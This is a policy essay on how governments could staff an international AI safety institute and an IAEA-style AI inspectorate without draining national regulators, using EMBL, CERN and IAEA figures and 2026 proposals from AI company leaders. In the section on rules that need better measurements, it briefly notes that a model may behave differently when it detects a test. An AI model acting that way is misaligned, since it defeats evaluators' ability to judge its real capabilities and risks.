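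Women made up 14% of the group and team leaders EMBL hired between 2011 and 2014, and 40% between 2015 and 2018. EMBL credits a coordinated effort for the increase. This was a different kind of target, but it suggests that a laboratory can change whom it hires within a few years if its leaders try.

A strict ban on hiring from governments would be unfair to people who had chosen public service, and the institute could easily evade it by hiring someone a month after they resigned. The institute would do better to publish how many of its recruits had worked in governance during the previous two years, and to have its council step in if the number rose too high. Newcomers would need more training, which would delay the institute's first results.

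Doctoral students at EMBL take almost four years on average to submit a thesis, so someone who started in autumn 2027 would finish in 2031. Fellowships for experienced engineers could be shorter. The IAIFI Fellowship, an American programme for AI and physics, gives each fellow one mentor from AI and one from physics. An AI institute could give each fellow a researcher and a regulator as mentors, so that fellows would know people at the AI Office before applying for jobs there.

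EMBL's ARISE programme trains people to run research facilities. It includes secondments to universities, companies and healthcare organisations in member states, partly to help trainees return to jobs there. A government could do something similar for AI by paying for a training post and promising the trainee a job at the end.

### Governance posts in the mandate

The institute's founding agreement could also reserve some posts for governance work. Staff in these posts might test models for member governments, advise treaty negotiators or develop inspection tools. Petropoulos and colleagues want their proposed European developer to study tamper-resistant chip features, which could help inspectors verify how people use AI hardware.

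Some laboratories already reserve part of their staff for work other than research. According to EMBL's annual report, about a quarter of its personnel, 505 of 1,990 full-time equivalents, worked in scientific services in 2025. Petropoulos and colleagues propose a large team of "systems engineers" to connect the institute's research with needs outside it. They note that DARPA spent 7% to 9% of its research and development budget on such people in 2017.

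A director who wanted famous discoveries might leave the governance posts empty or give the people in them other work. Member governments could prevent this by choosing the governance tasks themselves and requiring a separate budget for them. They would still need their own regulators, because the institute could not fine a company. If the institute filled the posts with people from the AI Office, Europe would have no more testers than before.

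### Why most of this fails in a monopoly

MAGIC's staff would work under strict secrecy and sign non-compete clauses, and *Taking control* (2023), which also recommends MAGIC, calls for security clearances. These rules would help keep dangerous models from leaking, but they would also stop knowledge from reaching regulators:

| Remedy | In a shared institute | In a monopoly institute |
|---|---|---|
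| Dual appointments | Possible, except between a regulator and a developer | Staff could not use what they knew in their other job |
| Secondments | Possible if people return | People could return but not share what they had learned |
| Users | Good for open research | Supervised remote access only |
| Fixed terms | Useful if governments have jobs to offer | Of little use while a non-compete clause lasts |
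| Recruits from other fields | Possible | Possible, with vetting |
| Training posts | Can supply governments | Would mostly supply the institute itself |
| Governance posts | Useful for testing and advice | The monopoly would be checking its own work |

Member states could exempt government inspection work from the non-compete clause and give inspectors the clearances they need to discuss secrets with former MAGIC staff. Secondments and fixed terms would then become useful again. But more people would know how to build the most dangerous models, which the secrecy is meant to prevent.

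### A plan for 300 people

Suppose several governments set up a shared safety institute that studies frontier models but doesn't build them. The numbers below are invented, although the shares of trainees and support staff are close to EMBL's.

| Group | People | Where they come from | How long they stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 90 | Mostly companies, universities and other technical fields | Five years, with a few extensions to nine |
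| Doctoral students and fellows | 75 | New graduates and people changing fields | Three or four years |
| Computing, technical and office staff | 75 | The general job market | Permanent |
| Users and dual appointees | 30 | Universities and AI companies, which still employ them | Three months to two years |
| Governance posts | 30 | Ten secondees from governments, 20 recruits from fields like cybersecurity and biology | One year for secondees, five for the others |

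The institute hires at most 15 people away from governance, compared with 60 in the earlier illustration. If governments soon replace half of them, seven or eight posts stay empty. Another ten people are away on secondment. Even if governments find no temporary cover for those ten, about 18 posts are empty, down from 30 in the earlier illustration.

In return, 30 people at the institute do governance work. Only the ten secondees are experienced at first, so governments probably lose more than they gain in the first year. Once the other 20 have learned the job, the institute does more testing for governments than the 18 missing people could have done.

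Governments also sponsor 15 of the 75 training posts and promise each trainee a job. If five people start a three-year fellowship every year, five finish at the end of year three and five more at the end of year four. Those ten are enough to fill the empty posts, even if nobody else who leaves the institute chooses governance.

At CERN's average costs, the 20 governance recruits on five-year contracts and temporary cover for the ten secondees would cost about CHF 6.4 million a year, and the 15 sponsored trainees another CHF 1.5 million, together about 4% of the cash EFAI can spend each year. Governments may find it harder to keep their promise of a job. The American testing centre had no open posts in autumn 2026, and the AI Office can't guarantee a place to someone who still has to pass its selection process.

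## Should governments build regulators and inspectors first?

Governments that already have AI laws should fill the posts at their regulators and testing teams before a new institute starts hiring the same people. Research doesn't have to wait for an international inspection agency, though. Such an agency would probably take more than two years to set up, and nobody yet has a reliable method for some of the checks it would have to make.

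### The case for rules first

*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, the 2026 LessWrong essay that blames weak enforcement and a lack of political will, considers three forms an institute could take. A merger of all the leading companies, combined with a pause, would help, but the companies' heads would never agree to it. A research centre could not make companies change their behaviour. The politically realistic form is a new laboratory that builds models, but in a reply under the essay, its author expects such a laboratory to stay two or three generations behind.

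The essay proposes that governments first agree on binding "red lines" that no developer may cross, for instance on AI that improves itself. They would then set up an agency like the IAEA to check that everyone complied. Companies already promised in Seoul in 2024 to say which risks they would consider intolerable, and the essay calls for making such promises compulsory.

The essay's prediction that such a laboratory would never catch up seems right. Even a full year of EFAI's computing time would not match one leading training run from 2025. But the essay is less convincing about how much an institute takes away from enforcement. Most of EFAI's first billion comes from companies such as AMD, which would hardly have given the money to inspectors. The essay also notes that the two ideas have different audiences, since people who worry about safety mostly discuss an IAEA while European industrial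 policymakers discuss a CERN. Cancelling the laboratory would therefore free little money for enforcement, though it would free some experts and some of ministers' time.

### What the IAEA does

The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear technology, publishes safety standards and helps countries respond to accidents. It is best known for *safeguards*, the checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material from civilian use to weapons.

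A country first declares to the International Atomic Energy Agency what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors visit the sites, compare the declaration with the operator's records, count and weigh items, and measure radiation to confirm what is in the containers. They fit seals and cameras to material that should stay where it is, and wipe surfaces to check for traces of undeclared work. Analysts in Vienna compare the findings with satellite images and trade records. If the agency can't account for some material, its board can report the country to the UN Security Council.

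Nuclear inspectors know how much missing material would matter. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a bomb, as 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

The IAEA employs around 2,500 people, of whom fewer than 300 are inspectors. Safeguards cost about €150 million a year, less than EFAI can spend in cash. Most inspectors are engineers, physicists or chemists who learn the job in several months of training, and they don't need to know how to design a weapon. The agency leaves reactor licensing to national regulators, and the American regulator alone has about as many staff as the IAEA.

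Good inspections do not guarantee peace. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that the IAEA had inspected for years, and Iran then suspended its cooperation. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage concludes that a similar agency would not be enough to prevent international crises over AI. A study in Lawfare argues that anyone designing such an agency has to take into account the failures of the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart in Iran, Syria and Russia.

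### What an AI inspectorate would need

Brundage thinks the agency would need access to AI chip supply chains, to find the biggest data centres, and the right to inspect them. Counting chips is mostly a job for engineers and accountants, but finding out what they have been used for is harder. Inspectors can physically examine an enrichment plant, as SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) points out, but outsiders can see very little of the training inside a data centre.

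Some nuclear specialists reject the comparison. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, accepts that safeguards give confidence about nuclear material but doubts that the model suits AI. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, also stress the differences between the two technologies. One is that AI has no stable equivalent of the significant quantity. Eight kilograms of plutonium is as dangerous now as it was in 1957, while 10²⁵ FLOP trains a more capable model every year.

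An invented example gives an idea of the staff required. Suppose the agency watches 100 large data centres, and a team of four spends a week at each of them four times a year. If every inspector can spend 20 weeks a year in the field, the agency needs 80 inspectors:

*100 sites × 4 visits × 4 people × 1 week = 1,600 person-weeks*

*1,600 person-weeks ÷ 20 weeks = 80 inspectors*

Each four-person team could include a chip engineer, a data centre engineer and someone who checks records. Only the fourth member would have to understand training code, so the agency would need 20 such specialists. It might want another 30 if it also tested models. These 50 would equal a quarter of the roughly 200 specialists at the main public bodies, so an inspectorate could weaken national regulators in the same way a research institute could. It would need many more people to keep permanent inspectors at every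 site.

### Did limits come before institutions?

The essay supports its order with history. It says that the nuclear, ozone and EU cases all began with a political agreement, and that the institutions and technical details came later. It also points to the treaty on chemical weapons. The record is more mixed:

| Case | What came first | What came later |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | IAEA, 1957 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 |
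| Ozone layer | Joint research plan, 1977; convention on research, 1985 | Binding cuts, 1987, with no inspectorate |
| Chemical weapons | Treaty, 1993 | Inspection agency, 1997 |
| EU AI Act | Political deal, December 2023; AI Office, January 2024 | Law in force, August 2024; full powers over general-purpose models, August 2026 |

In the nuclear case, an inspection agency existed before the treaty that required broad inspections. For its first decade, the IAEA inspected only the facilities and material that particular countries agreed to submit. The Non-Proliferation Treaty then required members without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all their nuclear material, and governments could give the job to an agency that already had inspectors and methods. CERN is older than both the IAEA and the treaty, but that is little evidence for building a research institute first, because particle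 physicists and nuclear inspectors do different work.

The ozone agreements partly support the essay. The 1987 Montreal Protocol required cuts in chemicals called CFCs before scientists had confirmed that CFCs caused the hole over Antarctica, and governments tightened the cuts from 1990 onwards. So governments can set limits before they have complete knowledge. But a decade of international research came before the first cuts, and the 1985 Vienna Convention, which the essay treats as the political agreement, contained promises to cooperate on research and monitoring but required no cuts. Countries still report their own production and trade figures.

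The essay is nearly right about the EU. The European Commission created the AI Office a few weeks after negotiators agreed on the AI Act, though before Parliament voted on it. The Act set one compute threshold and left many details to a code of practice, which independent experts finished in July 2025. The essay says that creating the office went smoothly, which is true of the legal decision but not of the hiring.

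Chemical weapons control fits the essay's order best. Even there, several governments held trial inspections at their own chemical plants before signing the treaty, and a preparatory commission then spent four years setting up the agency and training inspectors.

In the nuclear, ozone and chemical cases, scientists already knew how to measure the forbidden substance when enforcement began. The EU had no such measure of a model's dangers, and it chose a compute threshold partly because developers can calculate compute in advance.

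### What company leaders asked for in 2026

The essay counts the company leaders' public support for IAEA-style oversight among its best arguments, but that support became more qualified during the year. In February, Sam Altman of OpenAI told a summit in Delhi that the world "may need something like the IAEA", according to The Independent's *Sam Altman warns open-source AI could enable pathogens*. The Standard's *OpenAIs Altman says world urgently needs AI regulation* reports that he wanted a body that could respond rapidly to changing circumstances.

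By June Altman was promoting a forum, possibly led by the United States, that would set standards for advanced AI models. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reports that he and other company heads discussed it over lunch with the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies. In a July article he named the IAEA, aviation safety rules and international financial standards as models for the forum. Countries and companies that followed the rules would get access to the technology.

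The other two leaders proposed American bodies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares the plans:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, able to block a model's release from its first day.
- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants a standards body that the industry pays for and the government oversees, like the one that supervises American stockbrokers.
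- Altman wants his US-led forum to certify countries and companies.

ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that at the UN Security Council in September, Amodei asked governments to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that Altman asked for international standards and fast, accurate incident reports. Meeting these requests would require testers in many countries, but would not give foreign inspectors a right to enter an American data centre.

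The companies also have a stake in the rules. Former government evaluators and other experts told the Associated Press that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to want public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own safety rules, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the companies' offer only if governments and civil society help write the standards and the resulting standards are enforceable.

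The American government is a larger obstacle than the companies. At the same Security Council meeting, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed any new global governance structure, and China's ambassador warned against forming cliques that forced other countries to take sides. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* describes some American openness to voluntary cooperation. Voluntary cooperation might be enough for joint research or shared test methods, but an inspectorate needs binding rights.

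### Rules that need better measurements

A law can forbid developers from releasing a model that would help someone build a biological weapon. To enforce it, an official has to show that a particular model would provide that help, even if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Supporters of an institute argue that methods for showing this should come first, much as Frazier wants research to inform regulation.

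The history of nuclear testing supports their case. In 1963 the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, partly because they could not agree on how to tell a small explosion from an earthquake. The United States paid for a large programme of earthquake research, and from 1976 an international group of scientists designed a shared monitoring network. States agreed on a complete ban in 1996. Tim Fist, a technology policy researcher, uses this example in Center for Humane Technology's *We need AI treaties* to show that a technology can make an agreement possible. But the technology was not enough to bring the ban into effect, because the United States, China and several other countries have still not ratified it.

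Hassabis's plan also suggests that AI testing isn't ready to support strict rules. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he proposes that companies submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, until the standards body has shown that its tests work. After that, a model would have to pass them to enter the American market. The body would at first write the tests in consultation with the companies, and later build up enough expertise to write its own secret ones. He suggests updating the tests perhaps every three months. All this would take a lot of compute and some of the best technical staff available.

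But the same plan weakens the case for waiting, because the testers would improve their methods by using them on real models. The UK's AI Security Institute already works this way. A separate institute would be most useful for problems that take years, such as proving what a cluster of chips has computed without revealing a company's secrets. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that reliable verification could widen the range of safety commitments the two countries are willing to make. Their scientists can start work on the methods before either country signs a treaty.

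Countries also need experts to negotiate. When a government is offered a limit on training compute, it needs someone who can work out which of its universities and companies would be affected. Otherwise, it has to trust the companies or a more powerful government. The Centre for Future Generations makes a similar argument for its European developer, which it expects to increase Europe's strategic autonomy. A team of ten advisers would be a far cheaper way to improve a country's bargaining position. The UN has also appointed a scientific panel of 40 experts, according to the United Nations' *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The panel can tell governments what researchers already know, but it has no laboratory to do its own research.

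### Three possible orders

Suppose governments begin in January 2027. These are rough estimates of what each order could deliver by the end of 2028:

| Order | Likely results in two years | Experts it would use |
|---|---|---|
| Institute first | A director, a first cluster of chips, a few hundred staff and early research | Researchers and engineers, including up to 60 from governance if nobody limits hiring |
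| Inspectors first | Larger national testing teams, more investigations and trial inspections, but no international agency | Experienced testers, security and chip engineers, lawyers |
| Both together | Somewhat larger national teams, a small institute and the first shared test methods | Experienced testers for governments; mostly people from other fields for the institute |

If governments build the institute first, it competes with regulators for testers during those two years and gives them little help in return. New laboratories often start late, as EFAI has, and their first results may be unrelated to regulation.

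Starting with inspectors gives faster results if governments expand existing teams. The AI Office already hopes to hire more enforcement staff in 2027, and the American testing centre could grow as soon as it had the money and permission. An international agency would take longer, and there is no AI treaty for states to sign. The agency for chemical weapons opened more than four years after states signed its treaty, and the IAEA opened three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed it.

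The Future of Life Institute gave the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield $15,000 to support a plan for both institutions. That plan faces the political obstacles of any monopoly. A shared safety institute could work alongside national regulators without facing those obstacles. Ho and colleagues also keep research and rule-making in separate bodies, and one of their main worries is that the rule-making body's standards would not keep up with AI. An institute that supplied new tests every few months would help the standards keep up.

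Building up both the institute and the regulators is the best of the three options, provided that governments stagger the hiring. Regulators and testing teams would recruit experienced testers in the first year, while the institute bought chips and hired engineers, statisticians and graduates. Ministers' time is scarcer than money. A government that can manage only one project should strengthen its regulator, because companies are releasing new models now and the AI Act already applies to many of them.

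The institute could also give inspectors somewhere to practise. Teams from several countries could try to work out what its chips had been used to train, then check their answers against the institute's records. If the inspectors failed even with the institute's help, governments would learn this before signing a treaty that relied on inspections.
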